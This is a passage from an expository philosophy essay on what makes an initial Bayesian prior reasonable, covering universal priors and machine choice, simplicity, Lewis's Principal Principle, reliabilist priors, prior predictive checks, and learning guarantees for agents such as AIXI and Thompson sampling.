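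Neth argues that this undermines the reply about the long run. He relies on an argument that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any prior that a computer can calculate, a program can build a string by working out, at each step, which digit the prior makes more probable and writing down the other one. The string is therefore computable, but the prior never gives the next digit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole string probability zero. If the prior treats each digit as a fair coin toss, every step is a tie. Writing 0 whenever there is a tie produces only 0s, which is the endless run of black ravens that this prior can't learn from.

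Two computable approximations may each give zero probability to a string that the other treats as possible. They then fail the condition for merging, and Neth cites a proof that at least one of the agents using them must give some probability to their disagreement growing towards the maximum. If we accepted only approximations that agree about which strings are possible, they would all exclude some of the same computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid.

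### Choice

The constant is a more serious problem for an agent who has to act. The woman with the umbrella should break it if her probability for the curse is above 1/5. Suppose she uses a machine on which a world with the curse takes 20 more bits to describe than a world without it. Her probability for the curse is about one in a million, so she takes her umbrella. On another machine, where the curse takes one extra bit, her probability is 1/3, so she breaks the umbrella.

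If she watched other people leave home with their umbrellas intact, she would soon correct the higher figure. Unlike a forecaster, who finds out whether each forecast was right, an agent doesn't find out what would have happened if she had taken other actions.

Leike and Hutter report that no invariance theorem is known for AIXI, and later in the same paper conclude that there can't be one. They also measured how far the machine behind a dogmatic prior is from an ordinary one. The dogmatic prior's machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up. In the example with the two levers, ε was 0.1, which gives 4 extra bits. These would add at most four mistakes in pure prediction, but here they are enough to keep AIXI pulling the worse lever forever. Intelligence scores computed with a universal prior depend on the machine in the same way.

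### Looking for a natural machine

If one universal machine were clearly the right one, the constants would no longer matter. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of machine one of the outstanding problems in the field. It points out that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a code for describing all the other machines. It suggests that it may be easier to argue that a code is natural than that a machine is, but accepts that this doesn't solve the problem.

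Müller tried to weight universal machines by how easily they imitate one another. His strange machine can imitate the natural one after reading a single digit, while the natural one needs about a million digits to imitate the strange one. He therefore imagined a random walk that starts at any universal machine, feeds it random digits, and moves to whichever machine it is then imitating. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares could serve as the machines' probabilities. We could then average over all the machines, giving little weight to unnatural ones.

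He proved that there are no such shares. He constructed an endless series of machines, each of which leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk may follow the series forever. Stable shares exist for some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set. For every set that works, there is another that works equally well, in which all the machines print their results under different labels.

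The labels matter because the strings have to stand for something. A physicist describing a box of gas may list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and a state with a short description in one format may have a longer one in the other. Müller concludes that any attempt to remove the constants must fail because of this ambiguity. He has proved this for his own method, but for other methods he has a persuasive argument rather than a proof.

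Leike and Hutter consider a more modest test, which would accept a machine only if short programs translate between it and a reference machine in both directions. They object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. The test also might not exclude much. For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, translation in one direction takes 4 bits. In the other direction, the number of bits depends largely on the length of the policy's description, and "always pull left" is short.

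Solomonoff looked for an objective machine for a long time. Sterkenburg reports that Solomonoff eventually gave up and came to see the choice of machine as a subjective but essential way of putting prior information into the theory. The problem remains open. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), for instance, fixes one reference machine before it defines the prior.

### Why favour simplicity at all

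*Blunt Razor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that we have no alternative to favouring simple hypotheses. It assumes an infinite list of hypotheses with only finitely many at each level of complexity. If a hypothesis has a positive probability, say 1/1000, then fewer than a thousand others can be at least as probable, or the total would exceed 1. So beyond some level of complexity, every hypothesis is less probable than this one. The proof works for any prior whose probabilities are real numbers. Its author later thought less of it because it fails if we allow infinitesimals.

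Even without infinitesimals, the argument proves very little, because it allows probability to rise with complexity for the first trillion levels before it starts to fall. *Against Occam's Razor* points out that "complexity" can also mean anything here, because the weights must eventually shrink whatever order we list the hypotheses in, even if we order them by length in the language of grue and bleen. The argument therefore constrains only the tail of an infinite list, but the choice between "green" and "grue" comes near the beginning.

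Another argument gives rival theories equal probability and relies on the data to favour the simpler one. Suppose one theory says that all ravens are black, and the other says that the first white raven will be one of the first thousand we see, without saying which. Each theory gets a probability of 1/2, and the second divides its share equally among a thousand possibilities. After 990 black ravens, only ten of those possibilities are left, so the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the simpler theory. But this result depends on dividing the probability between the two theories first. If all 1,001 possibilities had started with equal shares, the odds would now be 10 to 1 against the simpler theory. The argument shows why a theory that could fit many outcomes can become less probable than a simpler rival when each theory's initial share is fixed, but it needs the principle of indifference to set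 those shares.

Sterkenburg examines a more ambitious argument, that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. Solomonoff's prior favours simple strings, and Solomonoff proved that its predictions converge on the truth if a computable process generates the data. Sterkenburg replies with a theorem that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. It covers all the priors that a computer can approximate from below and that give some weight to every process that can be approximated in this way. These priors yield exactly the predictions that Solomonoff's prior yields on one universal machine or another.

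Every prior in this broad class therefore counts as a preference for simplicity on some machine, including priors that put "grue" far ahead of "green". Any Bayesian who gives the true process a positive weight W has the same limit of −log₂ W on her total error, whatever else she believes. Sterkenburg concludes that the theorem depends on assuming that the world is computable, not on simplicity. An agent who makes only that assumption can still be sure of predicting well eventually, but she has no reason to start with the shorter hypotheses.

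People also defend simplicity by pointing to its record. Scientists have often preferred simple theories and done well, and the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity says that practice has vindicated the belief that better compression means better prediction. This is good evidence for someone who already expects the future to resemble the past in the usual way. It won't persuade someone who thinks in terms of grue, because her rules will have the same record as ours until 2100. The scientists also relied on their own sense of what is simple, which may not match the length of a program on any particular machine. And an initial prior comes before all evidence, so it can't rest on a record.

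Finally, we could treat simplicity as a basic norm that needs no further support. Clifton and DiGiovanni gave a preference for simpler hypotheses as an example of a principle that could justify a choice of beliefs. Someone who accepts the norm can avoid arguing in a circle, since she doesn't claim to have proved it. The norm also explains why the woman's fear of a curse seems unreasonable, at least when the hypotheses are stated in ordinary language, where the curse is an extra rule that nothing she has seen supports. It gives much less reason to call the deluded student unreasonable, because "I am a genius" is no longer than "I am ordinary".

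The norm of favouring simple hypotheses can't persuade anyone who rejects it. People who accept it may still disagree, because someone whose language treats "grue" as a basic term can follow it faithfully and expect blue emeralds. The norm therefore has to specify a language or a machine for measuring simplicity. Solomonoff later held that an agent should choose the machine based on what she already knows, but an agent choosing her initial prior doesn't know anything yet.

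## Priors that answer to chance, evidence and the world

A prior can suit the world well or badly even when the agent who holds it knows nothing and so can't check. Some philosophers therefore judge whether a prior is reasonable by objective chances, by what a person's evidence supports, or by the way the world actually is.

### Credence and chance

Ruth relied on this kind of link when she drew from the urn. She gave a red ball a probability of 0.75 if the urn was A, because three of its four balls were red and each had the same chance of being drawn. Coherence alone didn't require this, since she could have been sure of the chances and still coherently expected a white ball.

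David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), turned the missing requirement into a rule. By a chance he meant an objective feature of a single event, such as one toss of a coin or the decay of one atom within a year, that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. It also differs from a frequency, since a coin with a 50 per cent chance of heads may land heads seven times in ten. Lewis called his rule the Principal Principle because he thought it captured everything we know about chance:

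C(A given X and E) = x

Here C is any "reasonable initial credence function", Lewis's term for a reasonable initial prior. X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E is any other information compatible with X and "admissible" at that time. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) notes that Lewis called an agent at this stage a "superbaby". The rule also covers adults whose credences come from such a function by conditionalization.

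Information is admissible if it affects an agent's credence about an outcome only by affecting her credence about its chance. Suppose she is sure that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads at noon. If she learns that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, she may come to doubt that figure. If she doesn't, her credence in heads should still be 50 per cent. But if a reliable witness tells her after noon that the coin landed heads, she should be nearly certain of it, even though she still thinks the chance was 50 per cent, so the witness's report is inadmissible. Lewis had no definition of admissibility, but he suggested that facts about the past and about how chances depend on it are normally admissible. Some information has to be admissible for the principle to have any content, but the principle would contradict itself if all information were.

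An agent is often unsure of the chances too. In Lewis's main example, she divides her credence among three hypotheses about a coin:

| Chance of heads | Her credence in this hypothesis | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 13.5% |
| 35% | 22% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 51% | 40.8% |

The last column adds up to 62 per cent, which should be her credence in heads. If the coin lands heads, conditionalization raises her credence in the 80 per cent chance from 51 to about 66 per cent.

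The principle requires her to multiply the first two columns, but it doesn't determine the values in the second. Another person might give 90 per cent of his credence to the 35 per cent chance and 5 per cent to each of the others. His credence in heads should then be 38 per cent, and he would also be following the principle. Lewis accepted that this starting division depends on "the vagaries of initial credence and previous evidence". Since the principle gives both people the same likelihoods, 86 heads in 100 tosses would make them both almost certain that the chance is 80 per cent.

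Lewis's principle doesn't help someone who starts out certain that the coin is fair. After the 86 heads, he still gives the next one a probability of 1/2, as the principle requires, like the person who learned nothing from a hundred black ravens. Lewis granted that such a person may be unreasonably stubborn. He compared his rule to a moral code that forbids robbery but adds that anyone who robs should rob only the rich. The woman who fears a curse can also follow the principle, as long as she thinks that leaving home with her umbrella intact carries a high chance of disaster.

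### What Lewis left undefined

The principle applies only to reasonable functions, so its scope depends on what "reasonable" means. Lewis called an initial credence function reasonable if someone who started with it and always conditionalized would have reasonable beliefs after any course of experience. He didn't say what makes those later beliefs reasonable, but wrote that "we do make the distinction, even if we cannot analyze it."

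He did suggest some conditions. A reasonable function should obey the probability axioms and avoid dogmatism by giving every possibility some probability, if only an infinitesimal one. It should also favour worlds where the future resembles the past, and perhaps respect some carefully restricted principles of indifference.

Lewis thought the first three conditions were sound but too weak. Suppose two agents with reasonable initial functions learned the complete history of the world so far and every fact about how chances depend on history. They would then know all the present chances, so his principle would require them to agree about every outcome that has one. The three conditions don't guarantee this agreement, because we can slightly distort a function that meets them and get another that also meets them but disagrees with the first given the same information. Principles of indifference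 might rule out some of these functions, but nobody can obey many such principles at once, and Lewis found it hard to justify preferring some over others.

It is also hard to explain why credence should follow chance. Lewis hoped that chances, like everything else, depend entirely on particular events, a view he called Humean after David Hume. On this view, future events help determine the present chances, so a theory of chance can give some chance to a future in which that theory would be false. Lewis revised the principle in 1994 to deal with this. *A Subjectivist Theory of Objective Probability* sets out the revised version, in which an agent who knows the history and the theory matches her credence in A to the chance of A given that the theory is true. *Chance, credence, and the principle* (1998) objects that Lewis can derive this version from his own view only by adding constraints on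 inductive reasoning that a Humean can't justify. Wallmann and Williamson (2019) argue that combining the principle with subjective Bayesianism also conflicts with ordinary informal standards of what is reasonable.

### Evidential probability

The philosopher Timothy Williamson does without the agent's own starting credences. In his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he begins with a probability function P that measures how plausible each hypothesis is in itself, before any investigation. He takes a person's evidence to be everything she knows and nothing else. If K is the total of what she knows, the evidential probability of a hypothesis h for her is

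P(h given K)

P isn't anyone's credence, so the evidential probability of urn A for Ruth could be 2/3 even if she felt certain that the urn was A. Each calculation starts again from P, so a claim can lose its probability of 1 if she stops knowing it. Suppose Ruth draws a red ball, and her host then tells her that his lamp makes some white balls look red. If she no longer knows that the ball was red, K includes only the fact that it looked red under that lamp, and the evidential probability of urn A falls.

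On this account, the woman who fears a curse goes wrong simply by believing in it more strongly than her knowledge supports. But the account works only if P gives the curse little plausibility to begin with, and Williamson declines to define P. He holds that a theory can make good use of a notion before anyone can define it. That is often true in science, but here we need the undefined notion to choose between "green" and "grue", and someone who shares Ramsey's doubts about Keynes will say that he can't perceive these plausibilities either. Beddor (2026) points out in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* that Williamson also treats conditionalization as a basic norm and doesn't try to justify it.

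### Matching the frequencies of the world

Many psychologists and neuroscientists use a more concrete standard, which is that a person's priors should match how often things happen in her environment. *Population codes of prior knowledge learned through environmental regularities* gives several examples from perception. Light almost always comes from above, and people interpret ambiguous shapes as if they were lit from above. People's judgements of a bar's angle are biased towards the horizontal and vertical, and one successful explanation is a prior based on how often each angle occurs in nature. When a sound comes from far off to one side, owls place it too close to the centre of their gaze, perhaps because of a prior that favours the centre. Such biases cause errors in unusual cases but can make perception more accurate overall.

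Feldman (2013), in *Tuning Your Priors to the World*, objects that this standard contradicts the Bayesian philosophy of probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief rather than frequencies. His practical objection is that an agent who matches observed frequencies will overfit, adjusting too closely to the cases she happens to have seen. Suppose it rains one day in ten in a town, whatever the weather was the day before. A newcomer has about a 35 per cent chance of seeing no rain in her first ten days. If she then matches the observed frequency, she gives rain a probability of 0. Laplace's rule would give it 1/12, which is much closer to the truth. Feldman concludes that an agent who is uncertain about her environment should lean away from observed frequencies, towards simpler and more evenly spread priors. This is good advice for the newcomer, but it assumes that we can already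 measure simplicity and evenness.

The agent might aim for the true frequencies instead of the ones she has observed. *What Are the "True" Statistics of the Environment?* (2017) argues that even if true probabilities exist, observers with different information will estimate them differently, and there is no objective, general way to tell whose estimates are right.

Philosophers have long discussed a related difficulty with direct inference, the step from a frequency to the probability of a single case. *Two Problems of Direct Inference* notes that insurers, weather forecasters and doctors all rely on it. But every case belongs to many groups, called reference classes, with different frequencies. Suppose the woman with the umbrella has recorded rain on 30 per cent of October days, 60 per cent of days with a falling barometer and 10 per cent of days with an east wind. Today belongs to all three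 groups. If she takes 10 per cent as her probability of rain, she should leave the umbrella at home, but if she takes either of the other figures, she should carry it.

The usual advice is to choose the narrowest class. *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* says this is so plausible that its advocates, including the logician John Venn in 1866, haven't taken much care to argue for it. The advice favours October days with a falling barometer over October days in general, but it can't rank days with a falling barometer against days with an east wind, because neither class contains the other. She could look only at days with both, but her records may include just two of them, and the narrowest class of all contains only today. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish this problem about one individual from a problem that can arise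 when people use statistics and machine learning to make predictions on a large scale, and they set out to resolve the second.

Solving these problems would not give an agent an initial prior, because any frequency she has recorded is already evidence. Her initial prior could still happen to fit the world, whether or not she can know that it does. Beddor proposes that this fit is what justifies the prior.

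### Reliable priors

Beddor starts from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it tends to be true across situations relevantly similar to the believer's own. Gwen, for example, believes that the world is roughly as it appears. If that is true in her world and in all similar ones, a reliabilist counts her belief as justified, even if she can't refute the suggestion that she is dreaming.

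To apply this to priors, Beddor needs something that does for a credence what truth does for a belief, and he uses accuracy. A common score is 1 minus the squared distance between the credence and the truth, the same distance that appears in the accuracy argument for the probability axioms. The reliability of a credence is its average accuracy across the relevantly similar worlds. Suppose there are just two of these, one rainy and one dry:

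| Credence in rain | Accuracy if rainy | Accuracy if dry | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

Beddor then proposes that an initial prior is justified only if its reliability is high enough. He suggests that "high enough" means the highest score the agent can achieve on the topic.

The most reliable credence in a claim equals the share of the relevant worlds in which the claim is true. If it rains in three quarters of them, a credence of 0.75 in rain scores 0.81, while 0.9 scores 0.79 and 0.5 scores 0.75. Beddor proves a general version for every strictly proper measure of accuracy. A measure is strictly proper if, whenever expected accuracy is calculated from a coherent set of credences, that set scores higher than any other. A prior's average accuracy across the relevant worlds equals its expected accuracy calculated from the even prior,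 which gives each of those worlds the same probability. The even prior scores highest on that calculation, so it is the most reliable. This brings back a form of the principle of indifference, but the agent's surroundings now determine which possibilities get equal probability.

Coherence follows as well, because the most reliable prior always obeys the probability axioms. For an agent with that prior, conditionalization is also the most reliable way to update, provided she learns only truths and always learns that she has learned them. Beddor considers it an advantage that a single aim, accuracy, supports all of this, whereas other objective Bayesians list separate constraints.

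Some priors that satisfy Cromwell's rule do badly by his standard. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that the moon is made of green cheese has a regular prior, but it scores only about 0.02 in worlds like ours. A prior that favours "grue" also scores badly if most unexamined emeralds are green. The deluded student's prior fails too if he is ordinary in all the worlds like his.

The woman who fears a curse is a harder case. If her probability for the curse is 0.21, she should break her umbrella, yet her credence scores about 0.96 in worlds without curses, which would pass a threshold of 0.95. Beddor suggests that she fails the condition only if she can believe in the curse less strongly. If she can't, her prior meets the condition, even if it keeps leading her to break umbrellas.

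### Deceived agents and nearby worlds

Suppose that Ben starts with the same prior as Gwen and has the same experiences, but a demon makes appearances mislead him in his world and all nearby ones. If "relevantly similar" means "nearby", Ben's prior is unreliable and therefore unjustified. Yet he reasons just as Gwen does, from what seems to him to be the same evidence. Fogal and Worsnip's customer was rational to drink the petrol because it looked and smelled like gin, and Ben seems rational for the same reason.

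Beddor mentions two replies. The first is that Ben may be unjustified but blameless, since he has no way of discovering the deception. The second is that perhaps we should average over worlds where conditions are normal for forming beliefs, instead of over nearby worlds. Ben's prior would then be justified, because normal conditions don't include demons. This reply also handles the case of a benevolent demon who makes the moon out of cheese to suit someone's prior. But it requires an account of what is normal, which philosophers usually base on what our faculties are for. Beddor doesn't choose between the two replies.

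Williamson would deny that Ben and Gwen have the same evidence. Gwen knows that there is a tree in front of her, while Ben knows only that there seems to be one. On Williamson's view, they can share the same initial measure of plausibility and differ only in what they know, so he doesn't have to say that Ben started with the wrong one.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz had already considered and rejected a standard based on nearby worlds in his 2008 paper *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors*. He starts from the idea that a rational prior leads to the truth. The ideal prior can't give probability 1 to every truth, because that would confuse being rational with being well informed. People with access to Wikipedia know more than the ancient Greeks did, but they aren't much more rational. Schwarz therefore considers whether a rational prior might give high probability to whatever is true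 in the actual world and in all nearby ones.

Schwarz's first objection is about the shape of space. Physicists have found that spacetime isn't Euclidean, but it would be irrational to believe this without evidence, so the proposal must count some Euclidean worlds as nearby. It must also exclude worlds in which we are brains in vats, or we couldn't start out trusting our senses. But the laws of nature allow brains in vats and rule out Euclidean spacetime, so it is hard to see how the Euclidean worlds could be nearer.

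He also asks us to suppose that the moon landings were a hoax. It would still have been irrational to believe this on our present evidence, and the conspiracy theorists would just have been lucky. But on the nearby-worlds criterion, they might have had the better priors.

Both objections apply to Beddor's proposal if he relies on nearby worlds. The first has a further consequence, because his most reliable prior gives probability 0 to every world outside the relevant group. If no Euclidean world belongs to that group, the ideal agent rules out Euclidean space from birth and could never learn that she was wrong, the kind of dogmatism Lewis wanted to exclude. Beddor describes a variant that avoids this by giving every world some weight, with more for worlds that are closer or more normal. The most reliable prior then matches those weights exactly. But weights that cover all possible worlds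 and add up to 1 are themselves a prior, so whoever chooses them still has to explain what makes a prior reasonable.

Schwarz's own answer has much the same problem, as he admits. He proposes that rational priors give high probability only to what couldn't easily have turned out otherwise, where "easily" depends on our own priors before any evidence. So a prior is rational to the extent that it agrees with ours. When a reader asked what then makes other priors irrational, Schwarz compared his position to the view that torturing kittens is wrong because we value not torturing them, and called it peculiar. He said he would be happy to do better but didn't know how.

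### Checking a prior by its predictions

Statisticians can often test a prior without settling what makes a prior reasonable. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The Prior Can Often Only Be Understood in the Context of the Likelihood*, argue that a prior should be judged together with the model that connects it to the data. Together, the prior and the model give a prior predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible dataset before any data are collected. If this distribution gives high probability to data we know to be absurd, something is wrong with the prior or the model.

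Their main example is a published claim that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the most attractive parents had girls 8 percentage points more often than the others, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A uniform prior, which treats all possible differences as equally likely, gives a probability of 99.2 per cent that beautiful parents are more likely to have girls. But the share of girls among newborns is very stable, at about 48.5 per cent, and differences between large groups are rarely more than half a point. A uniform prior over differences from −50 to +50 points would put 98 per cent of its weight on differences of more than one point. Gelman and colleagues compare it with two bell-shaped priors centred on zero:

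| Prior for the difference | Best estimate after the survey |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 8 points |
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 points | 0.007 points |

The uniform prior amounts here to a strong claim that the difference may be large, even though it seems to express ignorance. It would work well with a survey of the same size on a question where the real differences were 5 points or more.

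An absurd prior can also be harmless. In a blog post, Gelman imagines someone weighing himself on a scale accurate to about 0.1 kilograms, with a bell-shaped prior for his weight centred on zero and a standard deviation of 10,000 kilograms. As a reader pointed out, this prior puts half its probability on negative weights, so it would fail any serious check of its predictions. Yet if the scale reads 80 kilograms, the prior changes the estimate by less than a hundredth of a milligram.

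These checks work because the statistician already knows a lot about births and body weights. They can't distinguish hypotheses that predict the same data, so they wouldn't help against the student's theory that his examiners are jealous. Gelman and colleagues admit that choosing a prior after seeing the data is incoherent, though they regard some incoherence as unavoidable in practice. They explicitly set aside analyses in which a researcher's prior comes before the experiment, as an initial prior always must.

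### Meeting a standard without being able to use it

An agent can carry out a predictive check herself, at least once she knows something about the world. She may be unable to tell whether she meets Beddor's standard, because that depends on what her world and others like it are actually like. This needn't be a defect, since someone with well-tuned priors benefits from them whether or not she can show that they are reliable. Pruss (2014) suggests that natural selection or God may have tuned our ordinary reasoning to a world like ours. We could then model that reasoning with priors that we have never stated and perhaps couldn't state. If we replaced them with our best explicit guess, we might lose the information they contain and reason worse.

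But a standard that she can't check doesn't much help her decide what to believe. Beddor discusses an agent called Ira, who becomes less confident with every green emerald he sees that the next one will be green. In a world like ours, Ira would do better to conditionalize on someone else's prior. Yet by his own prior, his way of updating is the most reliable one he could use, so if we advised him to adopt the most reliable prior available, he would keep his own.

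## Judging a prior by what it lets an agent learn

Ira can't find out whether his prior suits the world, but we can work out some things about a prior in advance, such as whether an agent who acts on it will learn to do well in each of a wide range of worlds. So another possible standard is that a prior is reasonable if anyone who acts on it is sure to end up doing about as well as someone who knew the truth from the start. The dogmatic prior would fail this standard because it can keep an agent pulling the worse of two levers forever, but much better priors fail it too.

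### Giving up too soon

Suppose Ruth can play either of two slot machines for free, as often as she likes. The left one pays 60 cents every time. The right one pays a dollar or nothing, and it is either generous, with an 80 per cent chance of paying, or mean, with a 20 per cent chance. She gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. She is impatient, so each payment is worth 80 per cent as much to her as the same payment one play earlier. Statisticians call this a two-armed bandit problem.

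One play on the right is worth 50 cents on average, which is less than 60, but Ruth should try it anyway because she may learn something. If it pays, her probability that the machine is generous rises to 0.8 and she expects 68 cents from each further play. If it doesn't pay, she can go back to the left. As a weighted average per play, this plan is worth

0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (½ × 68 + ½ × 60) = 61.2 cents

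Now suppose her first play on the right loses. Her probability that the machine is generous falls to 0.2, and her next play there would be worth only 32 cents. Even if that play were certain to reveal what kind of machine it was, trying it would be worth

0.2 × 32 + 0.8 × (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60) = 57.6 cents

That is less than 60, so she moves to the left machine. She learns nothing about the right machine by playing there, so her probability stays at 0.2 and she never goes back.

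If the right machine is generous, there is a one in four chance that her losses there will at some point outnumber her wins, possibly on the first play. She will then abandon it and earn 60 cents a play for the rest of her life instead of 80. More patience would reduce this risk but not eliminate it. If each payment counted for 99 per cent as much as the one before, she would leave only when her losses outnumbered her wins by three, and the chance of this on a generous machine is 1 in 64.

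Her prior is hard to blame, because it gave the truth a probability of 1/2. She updated it correctly and always made the choice with the highest expected utility. She knew from the beginning that she might abandon a generous machine, and judged that guarding against this wasn't worth it.

### Learning to act optimally

Leike defines the guarantee that Ruth lacks. A policy π is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every one of them,

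V*(history so far) − V^π(history so far) → 0 as time goes on

Here V^π is the value of continuing with π in the true environment, and V* is the value of the best policy for that environment from the same point. The history is the one the agent's own actions have produced. The definition has several versions, which differ in how the gap must shrink, for instance with probability 1 or only on average.

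Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayes-optimal agent has this property in a class that includes all computable environments. AIXI therefore lacks it with any universal prior. The proof uses an environment with two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 1/2. "Explore" leads down an unrewarded corridor so long that hardly any of the agent's discounted future reward is left when it gets back.

AIXI eventually stops exploring in this environment. If it kept exploring from time to time forever, its policy would be worth almost nothing each time it set off, and its estimates would come to reflect this, because AIXI's estimates of its own policy's value become accurate. But the environment started with some positive weight w and never loses any of it, since it predicted everything that has happened with certainty, so AIXI always estimates that it could get at least w/2 by staying. Once its estimate for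 exploring fell below w/2, it would stay. Now take a second environment that is identical up to the point where AIXI stops exploring, but in which exploring after that gives a reward of 1 forever. AIXI never finds out and falls short by 1/2 at every later step. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

An agent can avoid this without changing its prior by using Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent picks one environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. After her first loss, Ruth would still have one chance in five of treating the right machine as generous, so she would keep returning to it until she knew whether it was. Leike proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal on average in any countable class of environments if each has a positive prior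 probability.

This is a point in favour of Thompson sampling, but it doesn't help us choose a prior. No prior passes the test for agents that maximise expected utility over all computable environments, while every regular prior on a countable class, however lopsided, passes for agents that use Thompson sampling.

Meeting the guarantee can also mean giving up a lot of reward. In an example adapted from Leike, there are 101 levers. The first always pays 99 cents. One of the others always pays a dollar and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one pays. A Bayes-optimal agent that isn't extremely patient takes the 99 cents forever. An agent that uses Thompson sampling tries the other levers until it finds the one that pays a dollar, which takes about fifty unpaid pulls on average. It then earns one cent more per pull than the first agent, so it needs roughly 5,000 more pulls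 to recover its losses. Most people would surely prefer the first agent's policy, even though it is not asymptotically optimal.

### Traps

Ruth could always have gone back to the right-hand machine, but some mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can't go back. One leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. The good door is on the left in one possible environment and on the right in another. An agent that goes left gets the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the second, and an agent that goes right does the reverse. An agent that tosses a coin expects to lose half the maximum reward in both. In every case, the agent learns which door was good only when it can no longer switch.

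An agent's regret is the expected total reward of the best policy for its environment minus the agent's own expected total reward. In the example with two doors, whatever the agent does, its regret in at least one environment grows in proportion to time. So no agent can do well in every environment, whatever its prior.

Asymptotic optimality is a strange standard when there are traps. An agent caught in a trap where every action is equally worthless meets the standard, because no other action would do better. The standard also requires the agent to explore every trap, in case it leads to a high reward. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the summary that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal.

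The woman who breaks her umbrella every morning thinks she is avoiding a trap. An asymptotically optimal agent in her place would eventually go out with the umbrella intact and discover that nothing happens. But it would also eventually test whether a cliff is dangerous. We approve of only the first experiment because we already consider curses improbable and deadly falls probable. Asymptotic optimality can't replace that judgement, because it leads the agent to run both experiments.

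One response is to consider only environments without traps. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible and then switches to the best policy loses less and less, as time goes on, compared with an agent that followed the best policy throughout. In such environments, under some conditions on how the agent discounts the future, asymptotic optimality implies that regret per step shrinks to zero. This result is valuable for settings like casinos and video games, but using it as a standard for initial priors requires assuming that no mistake is permanent, which nobody could know before having any evidence.

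### Agents who learn about each other

So far, nothing in the environment has been trying to predict the agent. Suppose Ruth and Paul play matching pennies repeatedly. Each shows one side of a coin, and Ruth wins if the sides match; otherwise Paul wins. Each has a prior over the other's possible strategies, updates it after every round, and plays whatever then seems best. Ruth's best strategy depends on Paul's, which depends on what he believes about hers.

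*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a result about such repeated games that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published in 1993. Suppose each player gives a positive probability to the strategies that the others actually use, a condition known as having a grain of truth. If everyone also maximises expected utility, their play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only her own strategy. The players' predictions improve for much the same reason that the opinions of passive observers merge, and each player is already choosing the best reply to what she predicts.

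The condition is difficult for all players to meet at once. The set of strategies they consider possible must include the best strategy for a player with a prior over that set. Otherwise, each player may use a strategy that the others have ruled out.

A small example uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Each strategy in the example cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The set also includes a strategy that never defects first. Leike and colleagues explain that whatever prior a player has over this set, her best strategy is also in the set. So two such players will either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

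The set loses this property if we add one more strategy, tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A patient player might then want to offer cooperation again after a spell of defection, to see whether the other player responds, but no strategy in the enlarged set does that. Including all strategies doesn't work either, because there are uncountably many, so no prior can give each a positive probability.

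John Nachbar proved in 1997 that the problem goes deeper. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, set out his result as a conflict between four conditions. In games like matching pennies, no set of strategies meets all of them:

- each player learns to predict the other;
- the set stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails;
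- for every strategy in the set that randomises, there is one that doesn't, and that only ever makes moves to which the first gives more than some fixed probability;
- each player always has a nearly best reply within the set.

Matching pennies shows roughly why. If neither Ruth nor Paul randomises, a player who can predict the other's next move and plays a best reply to it wins the round. They can't both win, so at least one of them has failed to learn to predict the other or isn't playing a best reply.

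### Strategies that can ask about themselves

The 2016 construction by Leike and colleagues avoids this problem by allowing strategies that randomise in a way no predictable strategy can imitate. It also has to avoid an infinite regress, which arises when Ruth's program predicts Paul by running his program and his predicts her by running hers, so that neither ever finishes. Leike and colleagues instead give every program access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves.

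A program could try to make the oracle contradict itself by asking whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputting 0 if the oracle says yes and 1 if it says no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But the rules let it answer at random when the true probability equals the probability asked about, which here is 1/2. If it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the random answer is allowed. A reflective oracle isn't computable, but some are limit computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that eventually converge on the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell how long to wait.

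The set of strategies that programs can carry out with this oracle includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for players with suitable priors over the set. It meets all of Nachbar's conditions except the third, because it contains a strategy that, at round t, avoids the move the t-th program on a list of all programs would make, whenever that program is deterministic. Every deterministic strategy in the set therefore eventually makes a move that this one has no chance of making.

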